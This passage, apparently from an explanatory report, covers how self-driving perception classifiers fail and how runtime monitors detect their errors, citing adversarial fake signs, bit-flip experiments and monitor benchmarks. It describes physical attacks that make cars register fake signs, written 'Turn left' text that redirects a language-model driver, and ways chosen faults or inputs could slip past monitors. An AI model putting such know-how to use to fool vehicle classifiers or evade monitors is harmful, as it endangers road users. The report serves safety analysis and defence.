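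One likely reason is that many commercial systems keep a recognised sign in memory even if it drops out of later frames. This makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to fake one. Suppose the car captures 20 frames on its approach, each independent of the others. An attack that hides the sign in 90% of frames has only a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of keeping it hidden throughout, because a single recognition is enough to store it. A fake sign that the classifier recognises in just 10% of frames has an 88% chance of being stored. Consecutive frames look alike, so the real difference would be smaller but in the same direction.

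Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, tested fake signs with this memory in mind. They first measured how often different detectors recognised a fake stop sign on a sunny day:

| Distance | YOLO v4 | YOLO v11 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10–15 m | 93% | 95% | 100% |
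| 15–20 m | 44% | 87% | 100% |
| 20–25 m | 32% | 41% | 100% |
| 25–30 m | 17% | 62% | 100% |

The success rate averaged 83.3% across different distances, angles, light conditions and signs. It fell to 47.8% for the fake stop sign at night, but Ma and colleagues point out that a system with memory could still register the sign on every approach.

They then drove two commercial cars past fake signs, ten times for each scenario, and moved each car away between runs to clear its memory. The cars displayed the fake sign, either a 5 km/h limit or a children-crossing warning, in 97% of runs. Both cars were vulnerable, but two cars are too few to estimate what share of vehicles on the road are vulnerable. The experimenter recorded what the cars displayed, but not whether they slowed down.

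### How serious is the threat?

There are good reasons to consider these attacks a minor road risk. Few real incidents are publicly known, and someone who wants to cause a crash has easier methods that also work on human drivers, such as removing a stop sign. Misleading the classifier also may not change how the car drives. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work by Wang and co-authors in which attacks that made more than 70% of detections fail could still have no effect on the complete driving system. In simulations by Ma and colleagues, fake stop signs from earlier research never made the car stop, mainly because the detector recognised them too late.

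However, the fake sign that Ma and colleagues designed was recognisable from farther away, and it made the simulated car stop in all ten runs. The paper on self-driving platforms also cites an experiment by Sato and co-authors in which patches on the road surface made an automated lane-centring system leave its lane within a driver's reaction time, so even an attentive driver might not be able to correct the error.

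The best argument for defending against such attacks is that a manufacturer may install the same network in a whole fleet. Removing a stop sign endangers traffic at one junction, but an attack that works on one car could work on every car with the same software, wherever someone places the pattern. People may not notice the pattern, since only 21% of the 121 participants Ma and colleagues asked about their images thought the fake sign was real. Ferreira and colleagues warn that adversarial inputs are likely to get past general-purpose runtime monitors, so the car may need a monitor designed for them.

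Rain and darkness probably cause far more wrong labels today than attacks do, because so many cars drive in them every day. But attacks could spread quickly once somebody found a reliable method, so past incidents are a poor guide to the threat, and it makes sense for manufacturers to test for attacks before they become common.

Driving systems that use language models may also have new weaknesses. The Drive's *Research shows how self driving AI can be hijacked* reports on attacks that mislead these systems with written instructions on signs. In an example from The Decoder, a model that normally braked for pedestrians began a dangerous turn after the words "Turn left" appeared, and it could do so while still recognising the people in its path. The researchers used simulations and a real robotic vehicle. The Drive does not consider the attack a danger to existing self-driving cars yet.

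### How one flipped bit changes a number

A classifier can also give a wrong label when the image is normal. Cosmic radiation, alpha particles or electromagnetic leakage can flip a bit in the computer's memory, as Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021) explain in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*. Sometimes the flip produces an infinite or undefined value, which software can detect. In *silent data corruption*, the program gives a wrong result without crashing or reporting an error.

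The flip may affect a weight, which is a number the network learned in training, or an activation, which is an intermediate result for the current image. The network calculates new activations for every frame, so a corrupted activation usually affects one frame. A corrupted weight stays in memory and can affect every frame until the computer reloads it.

The damage depends largely on which bit flips. Many networks store numbers in a 32-bit format with one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 mantissa bits. The exponent sets the scale of the number and the mantissa holds its digits. For ordinary values, with sign bit *s*, exponent *E* and mantissa *M*, the stored number is

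(−1)^s × 2^(E − 127) × (1 + M / 2²³)

The number 0.5 has *s* = 0, *E* = 126 and *M* = 0. In binary, its exponent is 01111110. Flipping a single bit gives these results:

| Flipped bit | New value |
|---|---|
| Last mantissa bit | 0.50000006 |
| First mantissa bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 0.000000000000000000027 |
| Highest exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
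| Sign bit | −0.5 |

A change in the last digit of a weight is too small to matter. Flipping the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 makes the weight so large that its product can overwhelm everything else the network adds to it. In a weight of 3, that bit is already 1, so flipping it makes the weight almost zero. *TreeFI* (2026) uses this dependence on the original value to choose which faults to test, and needed up to 72 times fewer tests than an earlier method that also took the data into account.

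### What fault injection finds

In fault injection, researchers deliberately flip bits and compare the network's results with and without the fault. Geissler and colleagues did this with three image classifiers. In ResNet-50, a single flip in a weight turned a correct label into a wrong one, without any error message, in about 1.8% of cases, and a single flip in an activation did so in 1.3%. Flips in the highest exponent bit caused 99.8% of the silent errors from weights and 96% of those from activations, while flips in the mantissa caused none.

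These percentages are the chance of a wrong label once a bit has flipped. The risk on the road also depends on how often bits flip and on what the wrong label is. Geissler and colleagues point out that confusing a pedestrian with a cyclist is likely to be less dangerous than labelling a person as background.

In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) traced the effects of bit flips through to simulated crashes. They tested openpilot, a driver-assistance system whose network estimates lanes, other vehicles and the car's future path. In each simulation the car drove at 35 mph behind another vehicle, and the researchers flipped two bits in the network's weights. Each row of the table except the first covers 400 simulations.

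| Bits | Time of the flip | Unsafe following distance | Lane departure | Forward collision | Side collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | Random | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Chosen | Random | 31% | 68% | 21.5% | 59% |
| Chosen | Chosen | 42.25% | 76% | 24.5% | 61% |

Random flips caused almost no harm, while chosen ones often caused a crash, much as random noise does less harm than an adversarial input. There are over 53 billion possible pairs of bits, so an accidental fault is very unlikely to hit one of the worst pairs. However, the comparison probably understates the harm from accidental faults, because the random tests flipped only sign bits. The results of Geissler and colleagues suggest that flips in the highest exponent bit would have done more damage.

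### Protecting the memory and the network

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with each block of data. The usual type can correct one flipped bit in a block but can only detect two, which is why Zhao and colleagues chose double flips. However, the hardware can report a double flip in one block, and the car can then reload the weights or switch to a fallback. The experiment therefore applies mainly to cars that lack this protection or keep driving after the report. According to Geissler and colleagues, designers often protect only selected parts of the memory because error correction takes up space and computing time.

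A second form of protection limits the activations. Engineers run the network on training images and record the largest activation in each layer, which for ResNet-50 was between 1 and 45. During operation, an extra step replaces any activation above its layer's recorded maximum with either that maximum or zero. An activation of 10³⁰ caused by a corrupted weight then becomes at most 45, and the network can often still produce the right label. The method needs no retraining, and it did not reduce accuracy in tests without faults.

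The same check can raise an alarm. In the tests on ResNet-50, more than 97% of the faults that pushed an activation past its limit also caused a silent error. When all activations stayed within their limits, a corrupted weight changed a correct label in about 5 of 100,000 cases. These figures are for random bit flips. An attacker who could choose which bits to flip might look for a combination that keeps every activation within its limit and still changes the label.

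## How can inputs and internal activity reveal an unreliable classification?

*Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) explains that a monitor must look for indirect signs of an error because a car on the road has no correct labels to check against. *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems* (Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman) lists three sources of these signs: the sensor data, the network's intermediate results and its output. For example, a blurred image or internal activity unlike anything the training images produced can suggest an error, but neither proves that the classification is wrong.

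### Checking the image

The simplest monitors calculate a statistic from each image and raise an alarm when it crosses a limit. A monitor can detect blur by adding the brightness of a pixel's two neighbours and subtracting twice the pixel's own brightness. A sharp edge with the values 50, 50, 200, 200 gives 150 and −150 at the two middle pixels. If blur turns the edge into 50, 100, 150, 200, both results are 0. An image in which these results hardly vary is probably blurred, although they would also hardly vary in a sharp picture of a blank wall.

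A monitor can check exposure by counting the pixels at the darkest and brightest possible values. It can find a water drop on the lens by dividing the image into tiles and looking for one that stays blurred while the moving scene is sharp in the others.

These checks take only a few operations per pixel and need no access to the classifier. However, they raise no alarm when a sharp, well-lit image shows an overturned truck, or when a bit flips in the classifier's memory. Their limits are also hard to choose, because how much the pixels change is a poor guide to the loss of accuracy, as the results for impulse noise and fog showed.

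### Rebuilding the image

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the image from them. Engineers train it on images from normal driving, so it usually rebuilds familiar scenes better than unfamiliar ones. For an image *x* with *N* pixel values and a rebuilt version *x′*, the reconstruction error is

e = [(x_1 − x′_1)² + … + (x_N − x′_N)²] / N

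The monitor raises an alarm when *e* exceeds a threshold. Ferreira and colleagues think this method is more likely than conventional image techniques to detect semantic shifts, because the autoencoder learns from the training data what scenes normally contain.

Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, used the reconstruction error to predict crashes in a simulator. They measured the error in normal driving, fitted a gamma distribution (a curve with a long upper tail, used for positive quantities), and set the threshold so that only a chosen share of normal frames should exceed it. In their example, the average error was 0.038, and the fitted curve gives a threshold of about 0.065 for a 1% share. The monitor averages the error over several frames so that a single odd frame does not trigger an alarm.

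Three end-to-end networks that output a steering angle drove on three tracks at up to 30 mph. The 72 simulations included normal conditions and various combinations of darkness, rain, snow and fog. An alarm counted as a correct prediction only if it came at least four seconds before the car crashed or left the road. The best autoencoder gave these results at two thresholds:

| Intended false alarm rate | Crashes and road departures predicted | False alarms, normal conditions | False alarms, changed conditions |
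|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| 1% | 56% | 0.2% | 5.2% |

The paper's introduction reports a 1% false alarm rate alongside the 77%, but the detailed results show 4.6% at that threshold. These rates apply to periods of about three seconds, so the higher one means roughly one false alarm per minute of normal driving. In changed conditions, only about three in ten alarms came before a crash or road departure. The simulated weather also worsened gradually, so the monitor may have detected bad weather rather than anything specific to the coming crash. Stocco and colleagues advise caution about the long warning times for this reason.

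An autoencoder is a second network that must process every frame, but it can be small. One with a single hidden layer still predicted 72% of the crashes and departures. DeepRoad, an earlier method that compares each frame with stored training images, predicted 33% and needed far more computing power.

Reconstruction error can easily miss a small object because it is an average over the whole image. Suppose a deer fills 1% of the image and the error there is five times the usual 0.038. The overall error rises by only 4%, to about 0.040, still far below the threshold of 0.065. Ferreira and colleagues also point out that two networks trained on the same data may learn different features. The autoencoder may therefore rebuild an image well even though the classifier mislabels it.

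### Recording which neurons are on

A monitor can avoid this mismatch by observing the classifier's own neurons. Many neurons use a function called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. A neuron is "on" if its output is above zero and "off" otherwise. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, built a monitor from these on-off patterns in four steps:

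1. Train the classifier as usual, then run the training images through it again.
2. For each image it labels correctly, record which neurons are on in a layer close to the output. Six neurons might give the pattern 110010.
3. Store the patterns separately for each class, and add every pattern that differs from a recorded one in at most γ neurons.
4. While the car is driving, look up each new pattern in the set for the class the network has chosen, and raise an alarm if it is missing.

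The number of neurons in which two patterns differ is their *Hamming distance*. Suppose the set for stop signs was built from 110010 and 110110, and a new image produces 010011. The new pattern is at distance 2 from the first and 3 from the second, so the monitor raises an alarm if γ is 1 but not if γ is 2.

A plain list of patterns would quickly become very long. With 21 neurons, for example, each recorded pattern has 1,561 others within distance 3. Cheng and colleagues therefore store the set as a *binary decision diagram*, a branching series of on-off checks that merges identical branches. Looking up a pattern takes at most one check per neuron, however many patterns the set contains. In practice these diagrams can handle only about 200 neurons, so in a large layer the monitor covers just the neurons with the most influence on the chosen class.

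Cheng and colleagues tested the method on photographs of German traffic signs. The network mislabelled 3.27% of the images. They built the monitor only for the stop sign, using 21 of the 84 neurons in the last layer before the output.

| Distance γ | Inputs that raised an alarm | Share of these that were misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| 1 | 15.0% | 19.44% |
| 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% |
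| 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% |

At distance 3, an alarm meant that the label was more likely wrong than right. However, all eight percentages in the table are consistent with a test on only 240 images. If the test was that small, raising the distance from 0 to 3 reduced the false alarms from 71 to 5 and the errors caught from 8 to 6. That is a very good tradeoff, but six errors are too few to show that it would hold for other signs.

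The trade-off was much worse in a second test, on handwritten digits. Raising the distance from 0 to 2 cut alarms from 7.66% of inputs to 0.6%, but according to the published percentages, the share of errors caught also fell, from about 69% to 16%. Engineers therefore need labelled images to choose a distance for each network.

The monitor misses an error whenever the pattern is already in the set for the wrong class. It also doesn't measure how strongly a neuron responds, so outputs of 0.1 and 50 both count as "on".

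### Ranges and distances

A *box monitor* records the smallest and largest value of each neuron on the training data. Cheng and colleagues note in their 2023 tutorial that two groups, one of them Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, arrived at this idea at about the same time. Suppose one neuron ranged from 0.2 to 1.1 and another from 0 to 0.7. If a new image gives 0.9 and 0.8, the monitor raises an alarm because the second value is outside its range. Engineers can widen the ranges slightly to reduce false alarms. With an extra margin of 0.1, the monitor would accept this image.

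The box needs only two stored numbers and two comparisons per neuron, so it can cover much larger layers than a decision diagram can. Engineers can also try to prove that no combination of values inside the box makes the remaining layers produce an unsafe output. If they succeed, the proof applies whenever the values stay inside the box, which the monitor checks while the car is driving.

But a box includes combinations that never occurred in training. If the first neuron was high only when the second was low, values of 1.0 and 0.6 are very unusual together, although each is within its range. One remedy is to sort the training examples into clusters and draw a smaller box around each. Another is to measure how far the new values are from the average while taking into account how the neurons vary together. For neuron values *h*, training averages *μ* and covariance matrix Σ, this *Mahalanobis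 distance* is

D = √[(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)]

The covariance matrix contains the variance of each neuron and the covariance of each pair. With one neuron, *D* is the number of standard deviations from the average. For example, suppose two neurons each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. The values (2, 2) have a distance of about 2.1, while (2, −2) have a distance of about 8.9, even though each value is two standard deviations from its average. A classifier's monitor can calculate the distance from the average of each class and raise an alarm if the smallest distance is too large.

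The distance that counts as unusual depends on the number of neurons. With 100 neurons, the average value of *D*² on the training data is about 100, so a distance of 10 is ordinary. Thresholds that assume a bell curve can also be wrong. About 99.7% of values on a bell curve lie within three standard deviations of the average, but Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only 88.9% for an arbitrary distribution. Cheng and colleagues recommend the more cautious bound when nobody has checked the shape of the distribution.

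The Mahalanobis distance takes more computation than a box, since the matrix for 500 neurons has 250,000 entries. Its main limitation, which the box and on-off monitors share, is that it measures only how unfamiliar the network's activity is. A person whom the classifier mistakes for a pole may produce much the same activity in the monitored layer as a real pole, so the monitor may miss the error.

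### Preventing alarms from tiny changes

A slight change in daylight can switch a neuron that is close to its on-off threshold. Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, found that such changes caused too many false alarms on a laboratory race track, and developed a monitor that allows for the changes in advance.

For each training image, the method calculates the lowest and highest value each monitored neuron could take if every pixel changed by up to Δ. Suppose a neuron computes 2a − b, where a is 0.5 and b is 0.9. Its value is 0.1, so it is on. If both inputs can change by 0.1, the lowest possible value is 2 × 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.2 and the highest is 2 × 0.6 − 0.8 = 0.4. The neuron could be on or off, so the monitor stores both. If the whole range were positive, it would store only "on". The same calculation can widen the ranges of a box monitor.

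This guarantees that no image within Δ of a training image will raise an alarm. Engineers do the extra calculation before the car drives, and the check on the road stays the same. In Cheng's test, false alarms fell from 0.62% to 0.125%, while the monitor detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before. At ten frames a second, the monitor would go from one false alarm every 16 seconds to one every 80 seconds, which is still far too often for the car to stop each time.

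A larger Δ makes the monitor accept more patterns, including ones that should cause concern. Cheng found that some monitors with no false alarms raised hardly any warnings. The guarantee also applies to adversarial inputs, so if an attacker changes a training image by no more than Δ, the monitor will always accept it, whatever label the classifier gives.

### Detecting missed objects from a camera

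A monitor that checks the labels of detected objects cannot flag a pedestrian the detector has missed. Several researchers have therefore trained a second network to predict from the detector's internal activity whether the detector has made a mistake somewhere in the frame. Unlike the monitors above, this network learns from examples of actual errors.

Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues (2024), in *Run-time Introspection of 2D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems*, trained a detector on 60% of a set of driving images and ran it on another 20%. They labelled each frame in this second group "error" if the detector's mean average precision on it was below 0.5, and "no error" otherwise. They trained a second network to predict these labels from activations in the last layer of the detector's *backbone*, the part that extracts features from the image. The remaining 20% served as the test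 set.

One monitor sets the weakest activations to zero, for example the lowest 80%, before passing the activations to a second network, because weak ones may interfere with that network. On BDD100K, the monitor's rate of missed errors was 9 to 17 percentage points lower than that of earlier methods.

A frame can have a good average score even if the detector has missed someone. *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) therefore labels a frame as an error if the detector missed at least one object. Its monitor uses all four stages of the backbone and learns how much weight to give each.

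AUROC is the probability that a monitor gives a higher alarm score to a randomly chosen frame with an error than to one without. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For Faster R-CNN, using all four stages instead of only the last raised the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.84 on KITTI, but only from 0.70 to 0.72 on the more varied BDD100K. The most useful stage also changed, from the second on KITTI to the third on BDD100K, so engineers cannot assume that the best stage on one dataset will be best on another.

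On BDD100K, the monitor missed only 3.1% of the frames with errors. But with an AUROC of 0.72, catching that many requires rejecting at least 26% of the good frames. A higher AUROC does not guarantee fewer missed errors at the threshold in use. With another detector, DETR, the new monitor had the best AUROC on KITTI (0.91) but missed 21% of the frames with errors, while a monitor using only the last stage missed 6%.

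The monitor takes little computation. It has 1.8 million parameters, compared with 11.2 million for the earlier designs, and both it and those designs run in less than a millisecond.

### Detecting missed objects from lidar

Lidar data is much sparser than a camera image. In *Run-time Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems*, Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues (2024) found that far fewer than 1% of the activations in the last layer were above zero, so removing the weakest ones made almost no difference. Earlier layers, which keep more spatial detail, were better for detecting errors, but processing their larger activation maps takes more computing power.

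*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) reduces the amount of data to process by replacing each feature map with five numbers: its mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles. The best version uses an early and a middle part of the backbone, which together have 384 maps, so each frame becomes a list of 1,920 numbers. A small network then processes the lists from four frames covering 1.5 seconds, since a detector may lose an object gradually as something blocks the view.

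The monitor was tested on 150 scenes from nuScenes. A frame counted as an error if the detector missed any road user up to 50 metres ahead and within 5.5 metres to either side of the car's centre line, which happened in 15% of the frames. Using four frames instead of one raised the AUROC from 0.686 to 0.704. The choice of layers also affected the AUROC. The middle layer alone scored 0.694, the early layer 0.661 and a late layer 0.637. Adding the late layer to the best pair lowered the score to 0.692.

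The false alarm rate depends heavily on how many of the errors the monitor has to catch. The last column can be calculated from the other two and the 15% share of frames with errors.

| Frames with errors caught | Good frames rejected | Share of alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 27% |
| 80% | 50% | 22% |
| 90% | 64% | 20% |
| 95% | 76% | 18% |

With a single frame, catching 95% of the errors meant rejecting 82% of the good frames, so the extra frames help. But even the monitor with extra frames is nearly useless as an alarm at that setting, because an alarm raises the chance that the detector has missed something only from 15% to 18%. Yatbaz and colleagues present TRIM as an additional signal that needs little computation, rather than a safety mechanism on its own. The final network takes 0.16 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, and calculating the statistics takes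 less than a millisecond on a powerful graphics card.

TRIM also does not identify which object is missing, so it cannot distinguish a pedestrian ahead, for whom the car should brake, from a parked car at the edge of the road that it can ignore. The test covers only one detector and one dataset.

### Is access to the network necessary?

These monitors need access to the detector's internal values, which a carmaker may not have if it buys its perception software. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tested whether that access improves monitoring. The researchers used LaneSegNet, a network that maps the lanes around the car, and tried to predict when its average lane position error would exceed half a metre.

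A monitor that looked for unusual activations had an AUROC of 0.73. A monitor trained on examples of errors reached 0.77 with the same activations, and 0.78 with activations from the camera images added. This supports training on actual errors where labelled examples exist. However, a monitor that used only the finished lane map reached 0.825, and adding the activations did not clearly improve it.

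The same pattern appeared with VAD, an end-to-end planner. Activations predicted large errors in the planned path with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.92 for the path itself, the driving command and the car's motion. Predicting a path's error from the path is partly circular, but adding activations also brought no clear improvement for other failures, such as touching the edge of the road. Neither network is a classifier, and other ways of summarising the activations might work better. Still, a developer who proposes a monitor based on internal activity should first show that it catches errors a simpler check of the output would miss.

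## How can outputs, time and other sensors reveal an error?

The simplest check of a classifier's output rejects any label whose confidence score is below a threshold. This needs almost no extra computation, because the network already calculates the score. However, a classifier can be wrong and highly confident. Cheng and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and then gave it 10,000 pictures of clothes. It labelled about 4,000 of them as digits with a confidence between 0.95 and 1.

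### Why a network can be confident and wrong

Training is part of the cause. It usually minimises −log *p*, where *p* is the softmax output for the correct class. The logits of 4, 1 and 0 for our pedestrian give *p* = 0.94 and a loss of 0.07. Doubling the logits doesn't change the label but cuts the loss to 0.003, so training keeps pushing the logits apart after the label is right. The loss also covers only the training images, so it doesn't limit the network's confidence in a picture of a shirt.

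A classifier is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy: of all the labels it gives with a confidence of 0.8, 80% are correct. To check this, engineers sort labelled test images into groups with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. With *n_b* of the *n* images in group *b*, the expected calibration error is

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

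If the labels in one group have an average confidence of 0.95 and 80% of them are right, that group's gap is 0.15.

A well-calibrated confidence score can still be a poor monitor. A classifier that is right 90% of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.9 is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its errors from its correct labels.

### Softmax, temperature and energy

The confidence score is usually the maximum softmax probability, max_i p_i. *Temperature scaling* divides every logit by a constant *T* before applying softmax:

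p_i(T) = exp(z_i / T) / [exp(z_1 / T) + … + exp(z_n / T)]

A temperature *T* above 1 makes the outputs more even without changing which class scores highest. Engineers can choose *T* using labelled images to improve calibration, although a value that suits clear days may not suit nights. Adjusting *T* can also help detect unfamiliar inputs. With *T* = 3 and a threshold of 0.6, Cheng and colleagues could reject a large part of the clothing pictures while still accepting the digits. With these settings, our pedestrian's score would fall from 0.94 to 0.61, just above the threshold.

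The ODIN method adds a second step. It changes the image slightly to raise the top score, the reverse of an adversarial attack, because the score tends to rise more for familiar images.

Ferreira and colleagues describe an alternative by Liu and co-authors, the *energy score*:

E = −T × log[exp(z_1 / T) + … + exp(z_n / T)]

Lower energy means more total support for the listed classes, so the monitor raises an alarm when the energy is too high. The table uses *T* = 1.

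| Logits | Maximum softmax probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 0 | 0.94 | −4.07 |
| 14, 11, 10 | 0.94 | −14.07 |
| 2.97, 2.97, 2.97 | 0.33 | −4.07 |

The first two rows have identical softmax outputs, but their energies differ by 10. The first and third rows have the same energy, although the classifier clearly favours one class in the first and none in the third. The scores behave differently because softmax measures how far one class is ahead of the others, while energy measures how strongly the image supports the classes as a whole.

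Ordinary training does not directly control the energy. Adding 10 to every logit changes the energy but leaves the softmax outputs and the loss the same, so engineers need test data to check that low energy corresponds to familiar images. According to Ferreira and colleagues, output scores seem to be worse at detecting a classifier's errors than at detecting unfamiliar or altered inputs.

### Repeated passes and ensembles

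Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen neurons at each step. *Monte Carlo dropout* keeps it on during operation. The network processes the same image perhaps 20 times, each time with different neurons switched off, and the monitor compares the results.

Suppose two boxes both have an average output of 0.5 for pedestrian and 0.5 for pole. For the first box, every pass gives about 0.5, so the image itself may be ambiguous. For the second, half the passes give 0.99 for pedestrian and half give 0.01, so the answer depends on which neurons happen to be on. The monitor can tell these cases apart with the entropy H(p) = −Σ p_i log p_i, which is high when the probabilities are even:

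disagreement = H(average output) − average of H(each output)

The result is 0 for the first box and 0.64 for the second. High disagreement suggests that the training data did not determine how to classify such an image.

Repeated passes take time. If one pass takes 10 milliseconds, 20 in a row take 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels nearly 3 metres. Running them in parallel is faster but needs more hardware. Ferreira and colleagues judge that existing approximations of this kind are either too slow for real-time use or too unreliable for safety-critical systems. The passes also share one set of trained weights, so they can all produce the same wrong label.

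An ensemble uses several separately trained networks, and the monitor raises an alarm when they disagree. This works only if the networks make different mistakes. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) tested whether they do in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, using small images of characters and everyday objects. Even when the networks had different training data, designs and starting weights, the correlation between their errors was close to 0.60. If two such networks are each wrong on 1% of images, the second is right on only about 40% of the images the first gets wrong.

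Gottschalk and colleagues also trained networks to make independent errors. They could reduce the average correlation to zero, but the individual networks became less accurate. The figure may differ for road images, but developers can't assume that separate training produces independent errors.

### Rejecting a label

In *classification with a reject option*, the classifier may decline to give a label. The best threshold for rejecting depends on how serious each error is. Suppose a rejection has a loss of 1, and the outputs are 0.95 for "pole" and 0.05 for "pedestrian". If mistaking a pedestrian for a pole has a loss of 100, accepting "pole" has an expected loss of 0.05 × 100 = 5, so the classifier should reject. If the other 0.05 is for "tree" instead, and mistaking a tree for a pole has a loss of 2, the expected loss is 0.1 and the classifier should accept, although its confidence in "pole"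 is the same. These calculations require well-calibrated outputs. If the true probability of a pedestrian were 0.005 instead of 0.05, the expected loss in the first case would be 0.5 and the classifier should accept.

Engineers can add a fixed rule like this to any classifier. SelectiveNet, a design by Geifman and El-Yaniv that Ferreira and colleagues describe, instead learns to classify and reject inputs together. Joint training can improve both tasks, but engineers must retrain the whole network whenever they change the monitor. Joint training also makes the monitor harder for a separate safety team to develop.

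### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* gives a set of possible classes instead of a single label. It has three steps:

1. Take *n* labelled images that played no part in training, and calculate 1 − *p* for each, where *p* is the softmax output for the correct class.
2. Choose an acceptable error rate α. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and let *q* be the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
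3. For each new image, include every class whose softmax output is at least 1 − q.

With 999 images and an error rate of 1%, *q* is the 990th smallest score. If *q* is 0.97, the set includes every class with an output of at least 0.03, so the set for our person at the kerb is {pedestrian, cyclist}. The car can drive cautiously around either. A monitor could raise an alarm when a set is empty or contains classes that require different driving, such as pedestrian and pole.

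The method guarantees that the set contains the correct class with a probability of at least 1 − α if the new image and the *n* earlier ones are *exchangeable*, meaning that any order of them is equally likely. Exchangeability makes the new image's score equally likely to take any of the 1,000 positions in the sorted list, so it has at least a 99% chance of being among the first 990. The guarantee holds for any classifier, but a poor one produces larger sets.

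The guarantee holds only on average over all images. If 1% of the images show pedestrians at dusk, the sets could omit the correct class for all of those images and still meet the 99% target.

Distribution shift breaks exchangeability. If the 999 images come from clear days, fog may lower the outputs for correct classes and push more scores above 0.97. If 8% of foggy images score above 0.97, the sets contain the correct class for only 92% of them, and the car cannot detect the drop because it has no labels. A novel class is worse, because no set can contain "deer" if the classifier has no such class. Engineers can correct for some shifts by giving more weight to images that resemble current conditions, but they need to know how the conditions have changed.

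### Consistency from frame to frame

Objects on the road change gradually, which a monitor can also use to detect errors. Ferreira and colleagues describe a check by Kang and co-authors for flickering, where an object keeps appearing and disappearing in successive frames. Chen and co-authors instead learned from data how labels normally change over time and how large bounding boxes usually are in each part of the image.

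Suppose a classifier labels the same person "pedestrian", "pole" and "pedestrian" in three consecutive frames. An object can't change from a pedestrian to a pole and back, so at least one label is wrong. Even if the label stays "pole", the tracker may show that the object is moving towards the road at 1.5 metres a second, which rules out a pole.

An object's size in the image can also reveal an error. An object of height *H* at distance *d* appears about *fH/d* pixels tall, where *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels. With *f* = 1,000, a person 1.7 metres tall appears about 57 pixels tall at 30 metres. A box labelled "pedestrian" that is 200 pixels tall at that distance would mean a person 6 metres tall, so the label, the box or the distance must be wrong.

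These checks take little computation and need no access to the network. But comparing frames takes time, and Cheng and colleagues warn that a monitor may detect an error too late for full braking to prevent a collision. At 50 km/h and ten frames a second, a car travels about 4 metres while the monitor waits for three more frames. Real events can also look like errors, as when a person walks behind a parked van and reappears. And if the classifier labels a motionless person "pole" in every frame, with a box of plausible size, none of these checks will detect the error.

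### Comparing sensors

Lidar, radar or a second camera can provide evidence that the first camera's image doesn't contain. Zhou and co-authors compared the shapes in a network's labelled image with lidar points, according to Ferreira and colleagues. Ramanagopal and co-authors ran an object detector on images from two cameras and treated disagreements as possible missed objects.

Comparing sensors is well suited to catching errors that leave no confidence score to check. If lidar points show something solid 30 metres ahead and the camera's detector has drawn no box there, the detector has probably missed an object. The car can brake for the object without classifying it.

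A wrong label is harder to detect. A narrow, upright cluster of lidar points at the kerb may be a person or a post, especially at a distance, where the lidar records only a few points from the object. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that simple sensor signals are not adequate for monitoring pure classification. Radar measures speed directly, so it can help if the object moves, but not if the object is a person standing still.

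Some classes depend on information that only a camera records. Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, simulated sensor faults in Apollo, Baidu's driving system, which combines cameras and lidar. When a fault gave the camera image a light red tint, Apollo classified a green traffic light as red and stopped. Lidar could not correct the error because it does not record colour.

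Two sensors can also disagree when both are working. If a lidar is one degree out of alignment, its points shift sideways by about half a metre at a distance of 30 metres, enough to move them off a pedestrian's bounding box. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues point out in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that networks which combine sensors can compensate for a degraded one without identifying it, so finding the faulty sensor requires a separate diagnosis.

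### The dispute over camera-only driving

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and relies on cameras. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, has argued that additional sensors make driving less safe. In an August 2025 post reproduced by Electrek (2025), he asked, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" New India Abroad quotes Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy as saying, "The self-driving problem is not a sensor problem, it's an AI problem." Elluswamy argues that cameras already capture enough information and that the difficulty is extracting it.

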